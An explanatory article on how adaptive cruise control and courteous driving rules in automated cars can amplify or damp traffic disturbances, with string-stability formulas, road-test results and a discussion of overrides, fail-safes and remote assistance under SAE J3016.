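# Feedback Loops in Autonomous-Vehicle Traffic, and the Overrides and Circuit Breakers That Interrupt Them

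## Feedback, automated driving and the ways to interrupt it

An automated car tracks nearby vehicles with cameras, radar and laser sensors, and a computer chooses a response that the engine, brakes and steering carry out. That response changes the situation for everyone nearby, including other automated cars. Human drivers react to one another too, and their reactions can cause a traffic jam even without a crash or roadworks. Automation makes these reactions more uniform because thousands of cars can run the same software, so a rule that engineers choose for one car can control how many cars on the same street behave.

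Many of these rules are cautious or courteous, where courtesy means giving up one's own progress to make room for another road user. A car may keep a long gap, brake early, let another car go first, or stop and request advice when its software cannot identify an object. Any of these can be sensible for a single car among human drivers, but they can cause problems when many cars do them. Early braking can spread backwards through a lane, two cars can each wait for the other, and a car that has stopped for advice obstructs the car behind it. The question is when a rule that is careful for one car makes traffic as a whole worse, and what kind of interruption helps.

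### One car following another

The simplest case is adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance system that sets a car's speed based on the measured distance and speed of the car ahead. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how sensors take these measurements, an electronic control unit computes how much to accelerate or slow down, and actuators on the throttle and brakes carry out the change. The car's new speed changes the gap, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats.

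This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects in which a system's output returns as its input. *ECE 486*, a University of Illinois lecture course on control systems, describes the steps: measure how the system behaves, compare that with the desired behaviour, and act on the comparison. Ordinary cruise control, which holds a fixed speed, works this way. In Bernhardsson's *Introduction to Control* (2020), the gas pedal is the input, the car's speed is the output, and the slope of the road is the main disturbance. The alternative is open-loop control, which carries out a plan without checking the result; a car with a fixed throttle setting would slow down when it climbed a hill. With ACC, the main disturbance is usually the car in front, which, unlike a hill, can react to traffic and may be running a feedback loop of its own.

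ACC needs a desired gap, and engineers usually express it in time. Time headway is the time between one car passing a point and the next car passing it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a headway of 1.5 seconds puts 45 metres between the two front bumpers; at 10 metres per second it puts 15. A simple rule for cruising speeds is then

a = p(d − hv) + q(u − v)

where a is the follower's acceleration, d the distance between the front bumpers, h the chosen headway, v the follower's speed and u the lead car's speed. The numbers p and q fix how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. If the follower is too far back, the first term is positive and the car speeds up; if it is closing in on the lead car, the second term is negative and the car slows.

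This kind of feedback is damping, meaning that the response reduces the error that caused it. Amplifying feedback enlarges the error, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a faint hum becomes a squeal. Control engineers call damping feedback negative and amplifying feedback positive, without implying that positive feedback is good.

Delay can make a feedback loop that normally corrects errors amplify them instead. In a crude model, a car sits 8 metres too far back and once a second corrects its position by exactly the error it has measured. With a fresh measurement, the error drops from 8 to 0 and stays there. If the measurement is one second old, the car closes the 8 metres, closes another 8 because of the outdated reading, ends up 8 metres too near, and then retreats too far. Second by second, the error runs 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, 0, repeating indefinitely. If the car corrects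 only half the measured error, the sequence is 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, and the swings die out. If it corrects 1.2 times the error, the swings grow. Real cars change speed and cannot jump to a new position, but late information makes a strong reaction dangerous for them too, because the correction arrives after the error has changed sign.

A car can settle at the correct gap and still pass on a larger disturbance than it received. Gain is the size of a response divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. Suppose a lead car slows from 30 to 28 metres per second and stays there. At a headway of 1.5 seconds, the follower's correct gap shrinks from 45 metres to 42. If the follower reacts so late that the gap is already below 42 metres when its own speed reaches 28, it has to go slower than 28 for a while to open the gap again. If it slows to 27.6, it has responded to a disturbance of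 2 metres per second with a slowdown of 2.4, a gain of 1.2. The follower then returns to 28 with the correct gap, but the third car faces a bigger slowdown than the second did. If the gain stays above 1, the disturbance grows from car to car. A line of cars in which this does not happen has string stability, which Bavalatti and colleagues list among the difficulties of ACC.

A longer headway allows more time for a late reaction, but it reduces the lane's capacity even when it calms the flow. A lane in which every car keeps a 1.5-second headway can pass at most 2,400 cars an hour, compared with 1,800 at 2 seconds.

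### Loops between cars, and between cars and people

Within a lane, each car uses a feedback loop to adjust its speed to the gap in front. Its speed then affects the gap for the car behind, so changes in speed pass backwards along the line.

Cars that yield to each other form a different loop, in which one car's waiting causes the other to wait. For example, two cars may meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one, each programmed to proceed only once the other is clearly giving way or gone. Each stands still because the other might move. If the rule lets a car creep forward after a pause, two cars with identical software may creep at the same moment, detect each other's movement and stop again. The danger is deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for another and none can move. This can happen without any speed or distance growing.

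A fleet and its human helpers form a feedback loop through a control room. When a driverless car meets a situation that its software cannot resolve, operators provide remote assistance. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, defines this as information or advice that a person gives from a distance in such a situation so that the trip can continue. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving throughout. The standard treats remote driving, in which the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, as a separate activity. Remote assistance is now an ordinary part of the business, and in August AVSC (2026), an industry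 consortium on automated-vehicle safety, published guidance on how to train and assess remote assistants.

If requests arrive faster than the helpers can answer them, cars stand still for longer, and some block other cars, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment on the driverless-taxi company Waymo, Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could produce spiralling delays, worse than the shortage of helpers alone would explain. He calls this speculation, though it draws on his observations of the wider industry. He also points out that clearing a group of stuck cars may require freeing particular ones first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

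### Who must respond when something goes wrong

J3016 specifies who or what is meant to carry out an interruption. The standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control on a country road and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature on the motorway.

At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance in the broad sense, the system steers, controls speed or does both, while the driver watches the road and the system. If adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails, the driver is expected to take over at once. According to SAE International's description of the standard's scope, a driver who pays no attention still has the driver's role, because the levels are based on what the design expects of a person rather than what the person actually does.

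At Level 3, conditional automation, an automated driving system (the term used in J3016 from this level upwards) performs the whole driving task under stated conditions, while a person stays ready to take over on request. The person need not watch the road and must only be receptive, like someone who notices a ringing telephone without having listened for it, to use the standard's example. After the request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in five seconds.

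At Level 4, high automation, the system must respond to its own failures and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. It might pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. Any people inside are passengers. Level 5 divides duties the same way but removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer's claim to Level 4 indicates who has to act but is not evidence that the action will go well. The April 2021 edition is still current. Its main changes, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and the new terms for remote support. SAE International wrote a twin text with the International Organization for Standardization. The British standards body, BSI, listed that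 text as current and under review in September 2026, and its German counterpart, DIN, has registered a successor as a committee draft. The successor may change some of the vocabulary. Smith expects "mitigated risk condition" to replace "minimal risk condition", and SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend draft United Nations rules, already uses the newer phrase.

### Overrides, fail-safes and circuit breakers

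An override is a person's command that takes precedence over the automation. For example, pulling the red cord on an electric garage door disconnects the motor, so a person can move the door by hand whatever the opener's electronics are doing. Under J3016, driving systems at Levels 1 to 3 switch off immediately when the user asks. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay, and its designers may rule out a takeover altogether, on the grounds that a passenger who suddenly grabs the wheel can cause a crash. Regulators have begun to write similar distinctions into law. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that China's mandatory standards, which the industry ministry released in August 2026, require a driver override at Level 3 and make driver intervention optional at Level 4.

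A fail-safe design is one in which a failure leads to a state that its designers consider safe. Many gas cookers have a small heat sensor in the flame whose current holds the gas valve open. If the flame goes out, the sensor cools, the current stops and a spring shuts the valve, without anyone having to notice. J3016 describes a parking feature that works in a similar way. The driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key, and the car stops when the driver lets go. Such designs depend on having a safe state available. A closed gas valve harms nobody, but a stopped car may be a hazard in a motorway lane even if it would be harmless in a car park.

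Where no such state is close at hand, engineers use fail-operational design, which keeps a system working after a failure, perhaps in a reduced way. An airliner that loses one engine flies on with the other. The nearest equivalents in J3016 are Level 4 cars that switch to a backup power supply or a spare computing module when the main one fails. In both cases, the backup keeps the car running just long enough to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping somewhere better.

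A circuit breaker cuts off a process when a measured quantity passes a limit and keeps it off until reset. A household breaker opens when the current gets too high for the wiring, and stays open until someone resets it, presumably after unplugging the faulty appliance. Keeping the process off matters as much as cutting it off, because a breaker that closed by itself would send current to the fault again and might keep tripping and closing. Automatic emergency braking in cars lacks this feature, since it does not by itself keep the cruise control or automated driving system switched off afterwards. J3016 classes it as a momentary intervention, outside the levels of automation.

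An automatic breaker and a human override can both stop a car, but they protect against different things. The breaker acts within a fraction of a second and does not depend on anyone's attention, but it responds only to the quantity its designers chose to measure, at the limit they chose. It can therefore stop a car even when doing so blocks a fire engine. A person may see that problem at a glance, but has to be watching or reachable, understand what the car is doing, and have time to act.

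The automatic cut-off and the human override also fail for different reasons, which is the engineering case for having both. A faulty sensor can stop the cut-off from detecting a problem without affecting the person's judgement. If the mobile network fails, the remote assistant can't reach the car, but the onboard cut-off still works. Both are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many units at once. A badly chosen limit in shared software can stop a whole fleet, and a network outage can disconnect every car that relies on that network.

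When the automated driving system and a remote human disagree, which one prevails depends on the human's role. Under J3016, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the system's steering and speed. A remote assistant gives advice, and Smith suggests that a car's software might reject everything the assistant recommends, in which case the car stays where it is.

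## How a small speed change grows along a line of cars

In a single lane, a car using adaptive cruise control (ACC) reacts almost entirely to the car in front of it. This makes a single lane the easiest place to calculate when a rule that works for one car fails for a line of cars. Whether it fails depends on how large a gap each car keeps, how strongly it responds and how late its information arrives.

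### The gain from one car to the next

Researchers commonly describe ACC with the rule

acceleration = k1(gap − standstill gap − τ × speed) + k2(speed of the car ahead − own speed)

This is the rule from the introduction, with k1 and k2 in place of p and q. Here the gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the car ahead to the front bumper of the follower. The standstill gap is the few metres that should remain when both cars have stopped.

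The time gap τ sets how much distance the car adds as it goes faster. With k1 = 0.1, a car that is 10 metres too far back accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. With k2 = 0.2, a car closing on its leader at 5 metres per second brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The k2 term lets the car react early, because a difference in speed appears before the gap has changed much.

The time gap is slightly shorter than the time headway, which also includes the car's own length and the standstill gap. At 30 metres per second, with a 5-metre car and a 5-metre standstill gap, a time gap of 1.2 seconds gives a headway of about 1.5 seconds.

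To find the gain, suppose that both cars drive at the same steady speed with the correct gap, and that the lead car's speed then begins to swing slightly above and below that value. Let w be the lead car's deviation from the steady speed, y the follower's deviation, and g the change in the gap. The standstill gap cancels out, which leaves

rate of change of y = k1(g − τy) + k2(w − y)

rate of change of g = w − y

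If w swings regularly, repeating every T seconds, then y settles into a swing that also repeats every T seconds but has a different size and lags behind. Regular swings are enough for the analysis, because any speed change is a sum of them and this rule treats each one separately. Writing ω for 2π/T, so that a large ω means a fast swing, the gain satisfies

gain² = (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1τ + k2)²ω²)

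For very slow swings, the top and bottom of this fraction both approach k1², so the gain approaches 1 and the follower copies the leader. The follower hardly reacts to very fast swings, because the bottom becomes much larger than the top. Any growth happens at low and medium frequencies.

The swing grows at no frequency if the bottom of the fraction is never smaller than the top. Subtracting the top from the bottom and dividing by ω² leaves ω² + k1(k1τ² + 2k2τ − 2). Since ω can be as close to zero as one likes, this expression avoids going negative only if

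k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2

This is the condition for string stability. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a more general condition for any rule that uses the gap and the two speeds. For the rule above, it reduces to this one.

The time gap τ appears in both terms, so lengthening it always helps satisfy the condition. If τ is zero, so that the car tries to hold the same distance at every speed, the left side is zero and no choice of k1 or k2 can satisfy the condition. Researchers ruled out constant-distance control for this reason in the mid-1990s, according to Korbmacher and colleagues, and most ACC systems now use a constant time gap.

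Settling at the correct gap behind a steady leader is much easier, since any positive k1 and k2 will achieve it in this model.

### A worked example with two cures

With illustrative values of k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.2 and τ = 1.2 seconds, the left side of the condition is 0.144 + 0.48 = 0.624, far below 2. The gain peaks at about 1.27, for swings that repeat about every 25 seconds. If the lead car's speed wobbles by 1 metre per second at that frequency, the first follower's speed wobbles by 1.27, the second's by 1.60 and the third's by 2.03. The seventh's wobbles by about 5.2 metres per second, or 19 km/h.

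Faster swings shrink. One that repeats every 10 seconds has a gain of 0.45, so little of it reaches the second follower. Swings grow only if they take longer than about 17 seconds to repeat. The car therefore smooths out the quick jerks its passengers would notice most, but enlarges slow changes that may seem harmless from inside.

One way to stop the growth is to lengthen the time gap. With k1 and k2 unchanged, τ must be at least 2.9 seconds to meet the condition. The longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 30 metres per second, with the same 5-metre cars and 5-metre standstill gaps, a lane can pass about 2,350 cars an hour at a time gap of 1.2 seconds and about 1,110 at 2.9 seconds.

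The other fix is to respond more strongly to the speed difference. If the gap stays at 1.2 seconds, k2 has to rise from 0.2 to at least 0.77, so 0.8 is enough. The ride would be less comfortable. A car closing at 5 metres per second would brake at 4 metres per second squared from this term alone, instead of 1. Small errors in the measured speed would also cause four times as much unwanted braking and acceleration.

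Korbmacher and colleagues argue that ACC systems on the market are not string stable because manufacturers favour smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems respond slowly. If so, designing for the comfort of one car's passengers contributes to the growth of speed changes along the line behind it. Designers have proposed controllers that aim to avoid this conflict between comfort and stability. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) describes one that combines a constant time headway with a nonlinear rule, meaning that the response need not be proportional to the error.

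### What delay adds

The calculation so far assumes that the car knows the gap and the other car's speed instantly. Real sensors take time to measure, and the software takes more time to filter out noise. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use the same rule but make the car's information about the gap and the lead car's speed arrive late, while it knows its own speed at once. If that delay is θ seconds, repeating the calculation gives a stricter condition:

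k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2 + 2θ(k1τ + k2)

Moving the delay terms to the left gives k1τ(τ − 2θ) + 2k2(τ − θ) ≥ 2. The delay effectively shortens the time gap. If the delay is as long as the time gap, no values of k1 and k2 satisfy the condition.

The table shows how much the seventh follower's speed wobbles when the lead car's speed wobbles by 1 metre per second about every 25 seconds.

| Setting | No delay | Half-second sensing delay |
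|---|---|---|
| Original values (τ = 1.2 s, k2 = 0.2) | 5.2 m/s | about 14 m/s |
| Time gap raised to 2.9 s | 0.40 m/s | 0.79 m/s |
| k2 raised to 0.8 | 0.75 m/s | 1.1 m/s |

With the delay, neither fix is quite enough. The longer gap still damps this wobble, but swings that last longer than about half a minute grow a little. Full string stability would need a time gap of 3.4 seconds, or a k2 of about 1.4.

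Delay in the engine and brakes can amplify faster swings in speed. Suppose the car computes the right acceleration but carries out the whole command one second late. With k2 at 0.8, slow swings hardly grow, but swings with a period of around 5 seconds have a gain of about 2. The strong response meant to reduce the swings now comes too late, as in the introduction's example of outdated measurements. With half a second of delay, the same setting remains string stable. A longer gap is therefore the safer remedy when the exact delay is unknown, because a quicker response works only if the hardware is quick too. Connected cruise control, which adds radio messages from other cars, addresses the delay directly.

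The mathematics applies only to small disturbances. A car cannot go slower than a complete stop, its brakes have a limit, and a driver or an emergency system may intervene. When a growing disturbance reaches these limits, it becomes a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or stopped traffic that travels backwards through the line.

### Tests of cars on the market

According to Korbmacher and colleagues, Treiber and Helbing claimed in 2001, based on early simulations, that congestion would almost vanish if a fifth of cars had suitable ACC controllers. Such studies had to assume how the controllers behaved because manufacturers keep their software secret.

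Gunter and colleagues inferred the behaviour from measurements of the cars' movements. With ACC engaged, they drove each of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers behind a lead car, recording over 1,200 miles in total. In some runs, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others, it sped up in steps or slowed briefly by up to 20 mph. Satellite receivers recorded speeds and positions. The researchers used part of the recordings to find the values of k1, k2, time gap, standstill gap and delay that best reproduced each car's movements, then checked the fit against the rest.

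They did this for the shortest and longest gap settings of each model, and all fourteen results were string unstable. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between about 0.30 and 0.89, far below the 2 required even without delay. The fitted k2 was never above 0.34. For two of the models at their shortest setting, the fitted delay was longer than the time gap, so retuning k1 and k2 could not have made them string stable without also cutting the delay.

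These figures come from a simplified model of unknown software, so the researchers also tested a real line of cars. A modified Ford Escape that could hold a programmed speed led seven identical sedans, all using ACC at the shortest following-distance setting. The Escape drove at 50 mph (80 km/h), then quickly slowed to 44 mph. Each following car slowed more than the one ahead of it. The last dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC could work, and the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph along the line. Korbmacher and colleagues give the final drop as 19 mph, but that is the amount by which it grew.

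Growth from 6 to 25 mph over seven followers is an average gain of about 1.23 per car. With the values fitted to that sedan, including the delay, the formula gives a peak gain of about 1.28 for swings of about 35 seconds, which broadly agrees with the road run. A full simulation of the run reached only 21 mph, compared with 25 on the road. The model therefore understated the growth in this case, so the instability is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the fitting.

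*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a more varied line, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary in October 2019. The ten cars came from seven brands and model years 2016 to 2019, and included electric and hybrid cars. The team changed the order of the cars and their gap settings between runs. For each disturbance, it compared the largest departure from the steady speed at each position in the line, without using a fitted model.

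On a nearly flat circular platform, a robot car led the line at 30 or 40 km/h, braked to a lower speed and accelerated again. Across 33 such disturbances, the typical slowdown more than doubled between the second car and the last when all the cars used their shortest gap setting. It stayed about the same at the medium setting and shrank by almost half at the longest. The formula predicts this pattern, with a critical time gap somewhere in the middle.

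The second track had hills and curves, and the lead car tried to hold a constant speed. Where a downhill slope turned into an uphill one, the followers slowed and then sped up, and the disturbance grew from car to car. In one run at the shortest gap setting, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. The typical disturbance grew at every gap setting, although in the long-gap lines the growth was concentrated among the first few cars. Because the slope acts on every car directly, these runs do not cleanly measure the car-to-car gain. They do show that an ordinary road can start a disturbance without anyone braking.

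The Hungarian tests also measured how instability affects capacity. At the shortest gap setting, the line carried about 2,000 cars an hour in steady conditions, similar to human drivers. When the leader dipped from 40 to 20 km/h, flow was 407 cars an hour lower while the line sped up again than while it slowed down. The difference was 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the longest. After a disturbance that large, the shortest setting carried no more cars than the medium one, though the longest still carried the fewest. There were no crashes, but in several cases a driver or the automatic emergency braking had to intervene.

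The two sets of tests gave different results for long gaps. Gunter and colleagues found even the longest settings unstable, probably partly because their settings were shorter. The fitted time gaps at the longest setting in their tests were about 1.7 to 2.1 seconds, whereas the long setting in Hungary could exceed 4 seconds at 30 km/h. The disturbances also differed. A brief dip in speed consists largely of fast swings, which ACC damps, so a line of cars may shrink a short dip but enlarge a slow one.

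Ciuffo and colleagues estimate that the cars took about 1 to 1.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. Korbmacher and colleagues summarise an earlier Joint Research Centre test in Sweden, in which five cars from four manufacturers took an estimated 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, and disturbances also grew. These observed times include the effect of how gradually the controller adjusts speed as well as pure delay, so they cannot simply replace θ in the formula.

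Tests on public roads have had similar results. In a 2019 study, Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring in a line for almost 500 km. Korbmacher and colleagues report that other drivers kept cutting in and that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to maintain safely.

The cars in these tests with reported model years are all from 2016 to 2019. Manufacturers may have changed both sensors and software since then, so we can't reliably infer from these results how many cars sold in 2025 or 2026 share the fault. The formula still applies to any newer car that follows the same kind of rule, but researchers would have to measure that car's k1, k2, time gap and delay.

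### Whether human drivers do better

Growing disturbances count against ACC only if human drivers do better. Human drivers can create jams without an outside cause. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a circular track with no junctions, obstacles or narrow places. Korbmacher and colleagues recount that the cars began evenly spaced and moving steadily, but small variations in driving were enough to cause a jam. Tadaki and colleagues found the same in another ring experiment in 2013.

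When cars drive in a ring, a disturbance keeps returning to the same drivers, who can enlarge it each time. In an ordinary line, it leaves the experiment once it reaches the last car. A ring can therefore reveal slow growth that a short line would miss. Gunter and colleagues use the same fact in their mathematics, where a rule that is unstable on a ring cannot be string stable on a straight road.

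In January 2013, Jiang, Hu and colleagues tested a line of 25 cars with human drivers on a straight 3.2-km stretch of road in Hefei, China, as reported in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (2014). They asked the first driver to hold a constant speed and the others to drive normally without overtaking. Speeds varied more toward the back of the line. In some runs, the speeds of the rear cars fluctuated by more than 20 km/h, and when the leader drove at about 7 km/h, the rear cars sometimes had to stop.

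In four standard traffic models, the variation in speed grew faster and faster towards the back of the line, as it must when each car multiplies the variation it receives from the car ahead. Among the human drivers, it grew by roughly the same amount from car to car at low speeds and levelled off at higher ones. The drivers also varied their gaps at a given speed. One car's gap went from about 15 metres to more than 30 while its speed stayed close to 25 km/h. When Jiang and colleagues let the preferred headway in one model vary at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, the simulated growth matched the experiment well. On this evidence, human drivers enlarge disturbances, but more slowly over a long line than a fixed rule would.

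Ford's demonstration favoured ACC. Autoblog reports that the company and researchers from Vanderbilt University, where several members of Gunter's team also worked, put 36 drivers on an oval test track near Detroit. The lead cars slowed from 60 mph to 40 mph. When people controlled the speed themselves, each driver braked harder than the one ahead, and traffic towards the back sometimes slowed to a crawl. With ACC on, the cars did better in almost every braking event, and the result was similar when only a third of the cars used it.

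Ford sells the system and at the time offered it on 71 per cent of its US models, so it had an interest in the outcome. But its demonstration directly compared real human drivers with real ACC cars on the same track, which Gunter's tests did not. Both results can be true, because ACC may enlarge a disturbance by a quarter at each car and still do better than drivers who enlarge it by more. Gunter and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility open. Autoblog gives neither the gap setting nor the size of the slowdown at the last car. The ACC speed was set at 62 mph, which left the cars little room to overshoot their original 60 mph as traffic recovered.

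Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*. In their recording of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, with the leader averaging about 39 km/h, disturbances faded and no wave formed. When they fed the leader's recorded speed into a simulation of 24 identical followers using Gunter's ACC model, six bands of slow traffic formed and intensified. In a separate comparison of a calm run, the human drivers were nearly stopped 0.3 per cent of the time and the simulated cars 35.5 per cent. Estimated fuel use per kilometre was 370 per cent higher for the simulated cars.

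Giving both lines the same leader is good practice because it removes one possible cause of the difference. A comparison of this kind can show what a fitted model implies if many copies of it follow one another, but not how 24 real ACC cars would behave. If each car had the 1.28 peak gain calculated above for Gunter's sedan, 24 followers would multiply a slow disturbance by about 370 until some limit stopped it. A simulation with such values is bound to break down into stop-and-go traffic, whatever the human drivers do, and the result then depends heavily on how it represents hard braking, drivers taking over and other real limits on growth.

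Those limits appear unrealistic. The typical acceleration or braking of the simulated cars, measured as a root mean square (an average that gives large values more weight), was 6.2 metres per second squared in the calm comparison and 8.5 in the most disturbed one. An ordinary car brakes at roughly 8 in an emergency stop. Real drivers would not leave ACC engaged through continuous emergency manoeuvres, and in Gunter's road run the system disengaged long before that point. The fuel estimates deserve little weight for the same reason, although Zhou and colleagues say that the estimates apply only to the modelled scenarios.

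The evidence on human drivers is also narrower than the headline claim, because the main figure uses one selected run. Zhou and colleagues use other human runs for their fuel estimates. Those runs range up to "strongly amplified oscillation", and in one of them the drivers were nearly stopped for 15 per cent of the time. The recordings appear to come from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, since the city, the number of cars and one of the authors, Rui Jiang, are the same. That earlier paper combined all the runs at each leader speed and found that disturbances grew along the line. The calm run in the main figure shows that a long line of human drivers can absorb disturbances, but the wider experiment suggests that it often does not.

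### Whether identical controllers make it worse

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their result arises because identical machines make similar errors at similar times when they receive similar inputs. These errors can line up and reinforce one another. Human drivers differ from each other and from one moment to the next, so their errors tend to stay out of step. On this view, removing human inconsistency also removes a calming effect on traffic. The explanation matters beyond cruise control because automated fleets share software.

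The gain of a whole line is the product of its cars' gains at each frequency. Identical cars all have their peak gain at the same frequency, so the peaks multiply. If the cars differ, one may damp a swing that another enlarges.

For example, in a line of six followers with the original values from the worked example, a slow swing at the worst frequency grows to 4.1 times its original size by the sixth car. If k1 is 0.03 instead of 0.1 for all six cars, the worst frequency is lower, with a swing about every 49 seconds, and the swing grows to 2.8 times its original size. A line that alternates between the two kinds of car enlarges a swing to at most 2.4 times its original size, less than either uniform line. But the mixed line is still string unstable, because both kinds of car enlarge very slow swings.

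Variety among cars and drivers may slow the growth of a disturbance, but neither the tests in Hungary nor Sugiyama's ring experiment supports relying on it to prevent a wave. The Hungarian lines mixed cars from seven brands, and short gaps still more than doubled a disturbance. The drivers on Sugiyama's ring were as varied as people normally are, and they still produced a jam.

The simulation by Zhou and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of uniformity either, because replacing people with ACC changes several things at once, including the average gap, the strength of the response and the delay. A test of their explanation would compare a line of identical ACC cars with a line of varied ones that have the same average settings.

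Their measurements of human driving suggest another cause that fits the formula more directly. At low speeds, the largest gaps people leave grow slowly with speed. Above a turning point, which lay between about 14 and 34 km/h for the eleven drivers in one controlled test, they grow much more steeply. Zhou and colleagues argue that the extra room lets a driver absorb a small slowdown gradually instead of braking at once. The 22 commercial ACC cars in their comparison data showed no such turning point. A driver with this habit sometimes uses a longer time gap at higher speeds, which is the first of the two cures in the worked example, and an engineer could program the same habit into every car.

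## When courteous and cooperative driving calms traffic, and when it disturbs it

A car usually makes room for another by slowing down, which forces the cars behind it to slow too. The car-following rule from the last section can show when such a slowdown fades and when it grows. Road tests show how much one car can calm human drivers, but few tested courteous driving itself.

### One car makes room for another

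Suppose a line of ACC cars travels at 30 metres per second with the original values from the worked example: a time gap of 1.2 seconds, k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.2 and no sensing delay. Each car keeps 41 metres from the one ahead. To let a car join from a ramp, one car in the line drives 2 metres per second slower for 4 seconds, which adds 8 metres to the gap ahead of it, and then returns to 30 metres per second.

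The rule predicts that the slowdown will shrink over the first few followers and then grow. The first follower slows by 1.65 metres per second, the fourth by about 1.5, the seventh by about 1.85, and the fifteenth by about 9.6, or almost 35 km/h. A test with only five cars would therefore suggest that the courtesy was harmless. The dip shrinks at first because the line damps the fast swings within a few cars, but the swings of about 25 seconds keep growing and eventually dominate.

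The 8 metres are also only a small part of the room the newcomer needs. The gap is now 49 metres, and a 5-metre car that enters in the middle leaves 22 metres on each side. If every car keeps a 41-metre gap, the line must lengthen by another 38 metres. The courteous car is now 19 metres too close to the newcomer, so the distance term alone makes it brake at 1.9 metres per second squared. Restoring the gap can therefore disturb the line more than the courtesy did. Once every gap is correct again, each car behind is 46 metres further back than it would have been, a delay of about 1.5 seconds.

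A ramp repeats the disturbance. If it sends one car every 25 seconds or so, drivers approaching the ramp meet a wave about every 22 seconds, because they are driving towards the waves that travel back from it. That is close to the frequency that the line amplifies most, and the gain is still above 1.2 per car. An interval nearer 35 seconds between merging cars would produce the strongest amplification. Irregular arrivals would not solve the problem, because they contain swings of many lengths and the line would amplify the slow ones.

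If the lane is already full, merging also causes a lasting slowdown, because 144 cars an hour from the ramp displace 144 from the main road. In the model, traffic upstream settles at an average of about 23 metres per second instead of 30, however smoothly the cars merge.

All of these results come from modeling identical cars with illustrative settings, and real brakes and drivers would intervene before the largest swings developed. With either fix from the worked example, a time gap of 2.9 seconds or a k2 of 0.8, the disturbance from the same act of courtesy would fade.

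### A gap that invites the next car

A longer gap damps disturbances, but on a multi-lane road it also gives other drivers room to cut in. At 30 metres per second, a time gap of 2.9 seconds means 92 metres of open road, so a car that enters in the middle has more than 40 metres both in front and behind. The ACC car brakes to restore its 92 metres, and another driver can then enter the new gap.

This cut-in loop repeats but does not necessarily grow. Each time, the ACC car falls back 97 metres, or about 3.2 seconds, and slows the cars behind it again. The loop ends when drivers in the next lane no longer gain anything by moving over. This may happen quickly, since every car that leaves their lane makes room in it. Until then, the ACC car may brake so often that its long gap causes more disturbances than it absorbs.

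In the 500-km road test by Knoop and colleagues, other drivers kept cutting into the line of ACC cars, which confirms the first step. To measure the whole loop, researchers would have to compare how often drivers enter long and short gaps in the same traffic, and record how hard the ACC car brakes afterwards. A designer could weaken the loop by letting the gap recover slowly, but the car would then follow the newcomer closely for longer.

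### Courtesy as a penalty

Many automated cars choose their movements with a planner, software that compares possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a number that rises with, for example, lost speed, jerky movement and closeness to other cars. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, made a planner courteous by adding a penalty for the inconvenience it causes another driver:

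total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, H − H₀)

H is the other driver's cost if the automated car carries out the plan, and H₀ is that driver's cost in a comparison case. The number λ sets how much courtesy counts. The planner predicts how the other driver would respond to each option, adds up the costs, carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest total, and then plans again. The "max" adds a penalty if the plan leaves the other driver worse off than in the comparison case, but gives no reward if it leaves the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with research that found people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

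How the automated car behaves depends heavily on the case used for comparison. Sun and colleagues tried three cases, in which the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right in front of an automated car that is going straight. If the comparison is a car that carries on as before, the automated car goes first, because the human would have had to slow anyway. With either of the other two comparisons, it yields.

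In simulated lane changes, a higher λ made the car leave more room when it merged in front of a human driver. When the human was driving faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. The researchers also fitted the formula to 100 recorded lane changes by human drivers on a California motorway and tested it on another 53. The courtesy term brought the planned paths closer to those the drivers had taken, which is evidence that human drivers take some account of the person they merge in front of.

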